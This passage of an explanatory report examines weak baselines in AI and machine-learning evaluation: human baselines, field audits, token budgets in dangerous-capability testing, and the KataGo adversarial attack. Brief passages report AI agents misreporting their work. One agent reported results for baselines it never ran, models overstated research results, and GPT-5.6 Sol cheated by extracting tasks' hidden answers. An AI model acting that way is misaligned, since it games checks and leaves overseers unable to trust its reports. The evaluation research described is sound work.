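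The human figure for 32 hours came from sets of four eight-hour attempts at a task, counting only the best attempt in each set. One person working for 32 hours would have to learn the task only once and could build on earlier progress, but would lose the benefit of four people trying different ideas, so it isn't clear which would score higher.

The agents in *RE-Bench* used models from 2024, so the point at which experts overtook them is weak evidence about current models. METR's later work avoids choosing a single time limit by making human time the unit of measurement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then estimated the task length, in human time, at which each model had a 50% success rate.

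That measure still depends on whom METR timed. On a small set of real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that took a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so a model that can do it may save the maintainer much less than five hours.

### Pay and effort

A person can score poorly on a task through lack of effort rather than lack of ability. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) tested people on small visual puzzles through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short online jobs. It paid the first group $5 each, and some didn't follow the instructions. The researchers excluded those people, tightened the entry requirements and paid later groups $10, but also gave them more puzzles.

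Excluding careless people makes the baseline a better measure of ability. But if researchers exclude people because their answers are poor, they may also remove some who tried hard and found the puzzles difficult, which would make the human average too high.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports higher pay for a similar kind of test: $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct answer. It counted any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who skipped a puzzle after six seconds would lower the human success rate without really trying to solve it.

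### How people can solve every game and average 48%

ARC Prize also paid the people who tested ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's estimate from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The first statement is about what at least some people can do. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to *VISTA*, ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that each person had one attempt, was prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and was cut off at 30. A game could therefore count as solvable by humans even if eight of the ten failed. A game that only one person in five could finish would have a 62% chance of being kept.

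The score measures how efficiently someone plays. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by testers who completed it, excluding those who didn't. A score of 100% therefore means doing at least as well as a typical successful tester on every level, which is harder than doing as well as a typical tester.

Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 40, 50, 60 and 80 actions. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values, so the baseline is 60. The three people who took 60 actions or fewer get full marks, the one who took 80 gets part marks, and the other six get nothing. If scores are capped at 100%, the ten people average between 30% and 40% on a level that four of them completed.

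The choice between these standards changes how far behind a model seems. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, about 62 points below full marks but only 10 below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The smaller gap is the relevant one for judging whether Sol plays as well as an ordinary person. Low-effort testers may have lowered the 48% figure, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few people rushed through games without really engaging with them. They could have affected the baseline only if they completed levels.

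GPT-6 Astra passed both standards when it used its provider's memory features. At maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The size of that lead is less certain, because ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. Some people restarted levels to find a solution with fewer actions, but others had little reason to save actions, and the time limit discouraged long thought before each move. A bonus for using fewer actions might have produced a stronger baseline.

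The same difference between one person and a group appears in the original ARC puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) found that people solved an average of 64.2% of the harder set with three attempts at each puzzle, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. With one attempt, the average was 47.8%. Because some participants dropped out, the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on the remaining puzzles.

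A figure like 98.8% can rise but not fall as more people take the test, because each new person might solve a puzzle that everyone else missed. It is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but it would be a misleading baseline for a single model unless the model also got credit for every puzzle that any of several hundred runs solved.

### Average people, specialists and specialists with AI

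Average people are the right comparison for claims about abilities most people have, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. They are also the right group for testing whether a model could help an amateur do something dangerous. That test should compare amateurs who have the model with amateurs who don't, because the model's own score doesn't show how well an amateur could use it.

If an AI system is supposed to do a professional's job, it should be compared with the people who would otherwise do that job, working with their usual tools and time. For a routine emergency case, that could be a generalist with reference materials, and for one of the journal's hardest cases, it would be the relevant specialist or a hospital team. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should compete with individual physicians or with whole teams. Their results support the claim that MAI-DxO beats a lone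 generalist at these cases, but not that it beats a hospital.

Many professionals now use AI, so a hospital or company deciding whether to let a system work alone should compare it with specialists who have AI tools. A system could easily beat unaided specialists and still do worse than specialists who use the same system and catch some of its mistakes. It could also do better than specialists who use it, if they tend to overrule it when it is right. A test against unaided specialists can't show which of these will happen.

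Specialists who use AI are a poor baseline for tracking progress over several years, because they improve whenever their tools do. A model could get much better while its lead over them stayed the same. People working without AI are a steadier baseline, as long as each test involves similar people under the same conditions.

### What evaluators should report, and what they do report

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, recommend that evaluators design human tests as carefully as other scientific measurements. This includes recruiting enough people from a clearly defined group, giving people and models comparable tasks and instructions, and reporting the uncertainty in both scores. They turned their advice into a checklist, applied it to 115 human baselines, and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough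 nor well enough documented to support reliable claims about differences between people and AI.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out similar reporting rules for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Evaluators should report the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Evaluators should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If a human baseline isn't practical, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as experts' judgment of what a score means.

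Most benchmarks have no human baseline. In a review of language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 146 papers compared models with people and 305 did not. About a third therefore had a human baseline, counting even poor ones. Some tests may not need one, for example if they only compare models with each other.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' own reports from spring 2025 against the *STREAM* rules. All three included several of the recommended details but were inconsistent about many others, and some details appeared in none. Three reports are too few to describe the whole industry, and the companies have released many models since.

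A baseline can be weak even when a paper reports its test conditions well. Microsoft's 2025 preprint disclosed that physicians were banned from using references, but nobody could tell how much the ban mattered until Microsoft tested physicians without it.

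## How often advances rest on weak comparisons

The disputes over AlphaZero, chip layouts and launch tables show that a weak comparison can exaggerate an advance, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tried to find out by auditing whole fields. Most of their results are percentages of papers with some problem, but these percentages measure different things.

The weak-baseline rate is the share of papers that compare a new method with a weak baseline. The reversal rate is the share of claims in which the baseline beats the new method once someone corrects the comparison. The headline rate is the share of widely reported advances that shrink a lot or reverse after such a correction.

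Suppose 60 of the 100 papers in a field have a weak baseline. When those baselines are fixed, 20 of the new methods lose, 25 keep a smaller lead and 15 keep nearly all of it. Across all 100 papers, the weak-baseline rate is 60% and the reversal rate is 20%. If five of the 100 papers made the news, either rate among those five could be anything from zero to 100%.

Auditors have measured the weak-baseline rate in several fields and the reversal rate in a few, usually with small samples. None of them measured the headline rate.

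### Papers with a weak baseline

The largest audit covers graph learning, in which models learn from networks such as molecules or web links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than another paper had already reported for it on the same dataset.

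Ritzert calculated how much closer each method would have come to the best result on record if its better published score had been used instead of the low one. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have closed at least half the gap.

The 67.1% is the share of papers with at least one low score, so it doesn't mean that most baselines in graph learning are weak. The papers had about 31 results each. If low scores occurred independently, a rate of only 3.5% per result would put at least one in 67% of papers. Some of the better scores were probably lucky, because a popular baseline may have dozens of published scores and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. The extraction may also have matched results from tests that differed. On the other hand, the audit would have missed any baseline that every paper ran badly, because there would be no better score to find.

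*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 emotion recognition papers that used the same set of brain recordings. Of these, 31 ran comparable tests, and 21 of those included a table of earlier results. Thirteen of the 21 (62%) left out at least three published models with higher accuracy. Only four listed any result better than their own.

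The missing models may not really have been stronger. Khan and colleagues found that nearly 87% of the 101 papers had at least one serious error, most often in how they divided the data. Many researchers cut each recording into short segments and scattered them between the training and test sets, so the model was tested on recordings it had partly trained on. With six segments per recording, this raised accuracy from about 53% to over 90%, but accuracy stayed around 52% when all segments of a recording were kept together. The same mistake produced a similar rise on data from sensors attached to a watermelon. A careful researcher might therefore have had good reason to leave out an implausibly high score, although the audit doesn't show whether anyone did so for that reason.

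Some papers don't even compare their results with guessing, the simplest baseline. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on programs that predict which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. If 95% of the parts have no bugs, a program that always predicts "no bug" is 95% accurate. Of 97 papers that used such yes-or-no predictions, 39 (40%) reported no measure that would show whether the program did better than chance.

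### Claims that reverse

A weak baseline makes a claim doubtful, but finding out whether the result would reverse against a stronger baseline normally takes a rerun. The best-known reruns involve recommender systems, which suggest products, music or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. A longer study by much the same team, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods from conferences between 2015 and 2018.

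The problem was still there several years later. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) looked at newer systems that try to infer what a user wants at that moment. They selected 13 papers from leading conferences and journals and got the code for five to run. They tuned the simple baselines properly, with 35 to 50 trials for each configuration. All five new systems performed worse than at least one simple baseline.

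One of the five, DGCF, shows how this could happen. Its developers copied the settings for three baselines from their own earlier paper, which had not tuned one of the most important settings. In DGCF's published result on a dataset of Amazon books, its top 20 recommendations included 3.9% of the books it was supposed to find. A simple method that follows links between users and items found 6.8%.

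Shehzad and colleagues compared each new system with several simple baselines, any one of which could beat it, so the baselines had several chances to win. That doesn't explain the result for DGCF, because the same simple method matched or beat DGCF's published scores on all three datasets. The eight papers whose code was missing or didn't work create more uncertainty. The reversal rate for the 13 papers is 38% if all eight methods would have won a fair comparison, and 100% if none would have. The same calculation gives a range of 33% to 94% for the 18 methods in the 2019 study.

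The evidence also comes from a narrow set of methods. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that only six algorithms appear ten or more times in reproducibility studies of recommender systems.

Other fields have lower reversal rates. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from recent deep learning papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each task without pretrained models or a graphics processor, and allowed each program 30 minutes to run. They made five attempts per task and measured the baseline's strength as

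**strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)**

where "trivial" is the score of a crude rule, such as always predicting the average. A strength of 1 means that the baseline matched the published deep learning method. The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks (33%) the typical attempt matched or beat the published method.

These baselines weren't always simple. Of the 157 attempts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch. Claude could usually see the published score it was trying to match, and its training data may have included the original papers. Ellington and colleagues compared its results with published scores instead of rerunning the original methods, and some reconstructed tasks may differ from the originals. A published method that only ties with a baseline might still be easier to interpret or have some other scientific use.

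Yang and Wang's random sample contained 28 speed claims in topology optimization, and they tried to rerun the seven that linked public code. Six of the programs ran, and four allowed a meaningful comparison. Of those four AI methods, two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, and one was slower than the method it was compared with. One reversal in four is far below the seven in ten for fluid equations, but four cases are too few to show that the fields differ.

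The earlier re-check of seven papers on training language models gives no reversal rate, because the critics compared published scores without rerunning the trained models.

### Every new method wins

If each new method beat the best previous one, scores should rise over the years. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether this had happened in search engine research in *Improvements that don't add up*. A shorter account by the same group, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Many of these papers reported significant improvements, but scores on the standard document-search tests showed no upward trend.

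Researchers could easily have found stronger baselines. On one standard test, the free search program Terrier did better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores did rise on a different task, finding key web pages on a topic, so the audit's method could detect progress when it occurred.

Some of the claims could be true even though scores stayed flat. A technique can improve a poor search engine and add nothing to a good one, perhaps because the good one already solves the same problem another way. Armstrong and colleagues therefore argued that even a significant gain over a poor baseline should not be enough for publication. Nearly a decade later, Lin (2018) still found search researchers using "cherry-picked points of comparison". Lin contrasted this with language processing papers, which commonly listed the previous results and added a new one, creating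 an informal leaderboard.

Data balancing has a similar history. Many datasets have few examples of the class that matters, such as fraudulent payments. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, and researchers have proposed many variants. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of 69 studies proposing a method ranked their own best. A method that led in one study ranked below the new proposal in every later study that included it.

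Researchers seldom publish a method that loses, so most published methods would win even if every baseline were strong. The near-perfect record therefore doesn't measure how often baselines are weak. Intharah and colleagues also found direct evidence of weak comparisons. In 35 of 71 studies (49%), researchers chose the new method's settings, or the amount of artificial data, by looking at results on the evaluation data. In one study, researchers picked the best of 294 configurations for their own method and the best of two for SMOTE.

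Instead of creating artificial data, a researcher can lower the score at which a program flags an example as belonging to the rare class, but only three of the 71 studies included this baseline. When Intharah and colleagues tested it with two strong learning algorithms, it beat SMOTE on the measure these studies used most often. They also cite an independent benchmark of 85 SMOTE variants, in which the best ones improved on SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

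### Comparing the audits

| Rate | Field | What the auditors counted | Result | Papers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | Fluid equations (McGreivy and Hakim) | Unequal accuracy or an inefficient solver | 60 of 76 (79%) | All they could find that claimed a speedup |
| Weak baseline | Graph learning (Ritzert) | At least one score below a better published one | 67.1% of papers | Found through citations |
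| Weak baseline | Emotion recognition (Khan and colleagues) | At least three higher-scoring models left out | 13 of 21 (62%) | Mostly highly cited |
| Weak baseline | Software defects (Destefanis and colleagues) | No measure that allows comparison with guessing | 39 of 97 (40%) | Random sample |
| Weak baseline | Topology optimization (Yang and Wang) | No evidence of equal design quality | 8 of 28 (29%) | Random sample |
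| Reversal | Intent-aware recommenders (Shehzad and colleagues) | New method lost to a simple one | 5 of 5 | Leading outlets, working code |
| Reversal | Neural recommenders, longer study (Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues) | Same | 11 of 12 (92%) | Leading conferences, reproducible |
| Reversal | Neural recommenders, first study (Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues) | New method often lost to simple ones | 6 of 7 (86%) | Reproducible |
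| Reversal | Fluid equations (McGreivy and Hakim) | AI method slower than a stronger baseline | 7 of 10 (70%) | Mostly highly cited, simple problems |
| Reversal | Deep learning in science journals (Ellington and colleagues) | Automatic baseline matched or beat the published score | 12 of 36 (33%) | Public data, several fields |
| Reversal | Topology optimization (Yang and Wang) | AI method lost after correction | 1 of 4 (25%) | Random sample, comparable code |
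| Neither | Data balancing (Intharah and colleagues) | Study ranked its own method best | 68 of 69 (99%) | Mostly highly cited |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, even within one kind of rate, because auditors tend to choose fields they already suspect. They have little reason to spend months on a field whose comparisons seem sound. Shehzad and colleagues began with earlier studies that had found weak baselines in recommender research, and Khan and colleagues set out to test their suspicion that errors were common.

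The studies differ even more in their definitions than in their fields. Ritzert counted a paper if any one of its scores was low, while McGreivy and Hakim judged only the paper's main claim. Yang and Wang's rate depends heavily on whether doubtful cases count as failures. The reversal rates mix defeats with ties, and most leave out papers without working code.

These audits also count all papers equally, though some are much more important than others. A quarter of the software defect papers had never been cited. A high rate of weak comparisons among such papers would still matter to people who work in the field, but it would be little evidence about the advances the public hears about.

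### Why weak comparisons persist

Tuning a baseline takes extra work and can only make a researcher's new method look worse. Reviewers could counter this by demanding strong baselines, but Armstrong and colleagues found them willing to accept papers with plainly weak results. Armstrong's group expected that researchers would risk rejection if they compared their methods with the best existing systems, because few new methods were competitive.

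Reviewers also have difficulty checking baselines because they rarely have time to build one themselves. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, according to figures that Ellington and colleagues collected.

The history of data balancing suggests that researchers adopt better practices when the practices are easy and reviewers expect them. The share of studies without a test of statistical significance fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021, after a guide gave researchers a complete procedure and free software to run it. Over the same period, the share that chose settings using the evaluation data, which no common tool or benchmark discouraged, rose from 36% to 54%.

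Weak baselines can arise without dishonesty, because developers know their own method best and copying a rival's score from an earlier paper saves time. Ritzert found fewer low scores on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best results. This fits the idea that convenience is part of the cause, although those datasets may differ in other ways.

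### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now write whole papers, and they also seem to use weak baselines. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents produce 117 computer science papers, including the ideas and experiments. All three tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. The instructions told them to start by reading the newest research, so ignorance of recent work doesn't explain this well.

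Zhang and colleagues did not count how many papers had this problem, but they found that 24% departed from their plans, for example by omitting a planned baseline. One agent, Kimi Code, sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

Such problems can be hard to detect from the text alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human-written papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

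Another study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), found signs that an AI agent tends to choose easier tests. The researchers had The AI Scientist v2, a system that plans experiments and writes papers about them, generate 1,000 research ideas with the best published scores for each benchmark in the prompt and another 1,000 without them. When the prompt included the scores, the system favored benchmarks on which existing methods already did well, whereas its choices were spread more evenly without them. This result concerns the choice of benchmark rather than baseline, and the researchers did not run the proposed experiments.

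AI agents can also make the problem easier to fix. When Ellington and colleagues asked an agent specifically for strong baselines, it produced them in a single short attempt. The weak baselines in AI-written papers may therefore reflect the agents' goals more than their abilities.

### Estimating the headline rate

Rates for ordinary papers don't necessarily hold for famous ones. Suppose 30% of all claims rest on a weak baseline. Weak baselines produce large gains, which attract attention. If this makes these claims twice as likely as others to be reported in the news, they account for 46% of reported claims. But if prominent developers face more scrutiny, so that claims with weak baselines are only half as likely as others to be reported, they account for 18%.

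Well-known disputes also can't show how often advances rest on weak comparisons. AlphaZero kept about half its measured lead in the rerun, while the AI CUDA Engineer's advantage disappeared. People remember both cases partly because of the disputes, so a list of such cases would leave out advances that nobody questioned.

A sound estimate would start with a sampling frame, a complete list of claims to sample from, such as every performance claim in certain companies' launch announcements in one year or every AI result that certain newspapers covered. The auditors would then choose claims at random. Destefanis and colleagues did this for software defect papers. Their search returned 7,375 articles, which they checked in random order within each year until they had about 20 relevant papers per year. They estimated that about 1,585 of the articles were relevant, and could generalize to these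 from the 101 they sampled.

The auditors would also need to settle on a definition of a weak baseline before seeing any results. Even a fixed definition leaves room for judgment, as the differing counts in the topology audit showed. Two people should therefore judge each claim independently, and the audit should report doubtful cases separately.

Finally, the auditors would have to rerun the comparisons, with equal effort on both sides and enough repetitions to tell a reversal from a tie. Many published gains are too small for a rerun to settle. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model grades other models' answers. All 17 published improvements that Anand recovered for MT-Bench, one of these benchmarks, were smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. A rerun of such a comparison could go either way by chance,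 so the audit would need a separate category for inconclusive results.

Reruns would also take the most work. To estimate a reversal rate to within 10 percentage points, auditors would need up to 96 usable reruns. Yang and Wang got four from a random sample of 28 claims. At that rate, the auditors would have to start with about 670 headline claims. They would probably lose many of these because companies often keep their systems private. The claims that nobody can rerun might also be weaker or stronger than the rest.

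## When the AI system is the underpowered side

A doctor without reference books and a chess program with too little memory both score below their ability. Inadequate resources can also lower an AI system's score, and anyone who relies on that score will underestimate the system.

The mistake matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers stopped it too early or left out a tool it needed. Developers use these results to choose safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI adapted the model's safeguards accordingly.

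AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how testing a model with a small token budget could miss a danger. A model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold for concern. Many attackers could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

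AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed if the limit had been 10 million.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much typical token budgets understate what models can do. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in one simple harness. In each run, the model had a large token budget, could summarize its earlier work when the conversation grew long, and could submit up to 999 answers.

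| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Points gained beyond the typical budget | Points gained from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
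| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, because extra submissions also use tokens. The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so solving one more would add 8.3 percentage points.

The coding tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large. They gain more from a smaller starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two coding tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models stopped improving within it, possibly because they had no good way to check their answers. An agent that can run its code or try out an exploit has more use for extra tokens.

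The gains from repeated submissions partly reflect generous scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. Feedback also increased the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. That feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit worked, but not for someone with an open medical question. Evaluators who provide it where users wouldn't have it will overestimate the model.

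Running a model several times doesn't always help. Splitting the same total budget across ten independent runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

### Missing tools and unsuitable harnesses

Some failures come from tasks that the model could not have completed in the setup it was given. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it first estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time) at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed access that the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the estimate by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. Because METR reviewed only failures, this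 correction was likely to raise the score. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same percentage, so the faulty tasks had barely affected the comparison between the two models.

The harness can make a large difference. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) cites an ARC-AGI-3 case in which two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But a developer's own harness doesn't always get more out of its model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

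Both products are mainly for people who check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon in Codex was less than an hour, though METR measured it on a somewhat different set of tasks.

METR's results also limit how far AISI's findings generalize, because a token budget that is enough for one kind of task can be far too small for another. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens on METR's software tasks, while about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed between 10 and 50 million.

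Researchers can also understate what AI can do by testing outdated models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, in which the median gap between the models tested and the frontier at the time of testing was 10.85 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The largest uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon came from how to score cheating, such as extracting a task's hidden answer. METR (2026) estimated the horizon at about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

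### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

In July 2025 AISI published a protocol to make elicitation experiments easier to reproduce and compare. In working order, its main steps are:

1. Measure the model in a suitable baseline setup, so that any later improvement has something to be compared with.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a small pilot study before the full experiment.
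4. Prevent data leakage, and allow for differences between the tasks used for development and those used for the final test.
5. Look for egregious failures and fix them.
6. Make sure the model has suitable external tools and uses them properly.
7. Try every prompting technique that could help, including asking the model to reason step by step.
8. Report what worked and what didn't in a standard format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

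The fourth and fifth steps can conflict, because repeatedly fixing failures on the final test amounts to tuning on it. METR's 2024 guidelines address this by having evaluators improve the prompts and harness as much as they reasonably can on a separate development set. On the final test, evaluators may correct only spurious failures. For example, they can repair a tool that crashed and run the task again, but a failure caused by the model's bad strategy still counts.

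AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model. A well-funded group could run many copies of a model together, while a novice might not know how to write a good prompt. The same model can therefore have several valid scores, each for a different kind of user.

AISI's published summary doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Its later work suggests that a token budget is large enough when raising it further no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular also track the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls while a larger budget lets more attempts finish the task, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

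### Apple's puzzles

Three well-known claims of AI weakness show how differently such criticisms can turn out. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved it with small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

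Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so even a perfect player would fail with 13 or more disks.

Alex Lawsen made this argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus listed as co-author. In a quick test, several models wrote a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Writing the program is an easier test in one respect, since the solution is in many textbooks and the model doesn't have to carry it out. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mathematical errors.

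The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, because eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. But a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that reasoning breaks down at a certain size, because even rare errors add up over many moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish eight disks without an error 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks only 2% of the time.

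Another of Apple's puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had a worse fault. It has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models got no credit on impossible versions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Those versions need a larger boat, which may make them easier than some versions with fewer pairs.

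The test conditions therefore fully explain the failures on the largest Hanoi stacks and the impossible river crossings, but not the errors on medium-sized stacks. Those errors support the narrower claim that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps without tools.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays better than any human. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. In the first version of their paper, they reported that their program won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be close to superhuman.

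Go players objected to both the low search settings and the rules. The attacking program took a small corner and scattered a few doomed stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo, apparently winning, passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Human players would then have agreed to remove the doomed stones, and KataGo would have won easily. But the match used computer rules under which every stone left on the board counts as alive, so KataGo got no points for the territory around the doomed stones.

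The researchers replied that these rules were standard for computer Go and that KataGo supported them. Still, the result depended on a scoring convention that few human players use, and KataGo could avoid losing this way by not passing too early.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then gave KataGo that defense and trained a new attacker, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman search settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The new attack didn't depend on the scoring rules. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until the attacker captured it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player.

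The critics were largely right about the first attack, but fixing the conditions didn't eliminate KataGo's weakness. The weakness was narrow, since KataGo remained superhuman against opponents who played ordinary Go.

### Epoch AI's research trial

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), Epoch AI reported a test of whether models could make a machine learning discovery by themselves. The models had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results.

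The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, so a small budget doesn't obviously explain their shortfall. But the human baseline was unusually strong. SDPO is a published success, and most research ideas fail, so a typical researcher with the same time and money might also have fallen well short of it. The trial shows that the models didn't match one good human result, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher. Because the trial used only one target method, the difference between 15% and 2% may also be partly luck.

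Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew about SDPO. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so their shortfall can't be due only to a lack of ideas. They may have carried out the method badly, or the setup may have held them back. Giving the earlier models a full description of SDPO and running them in the same setup would help separate these explanations.

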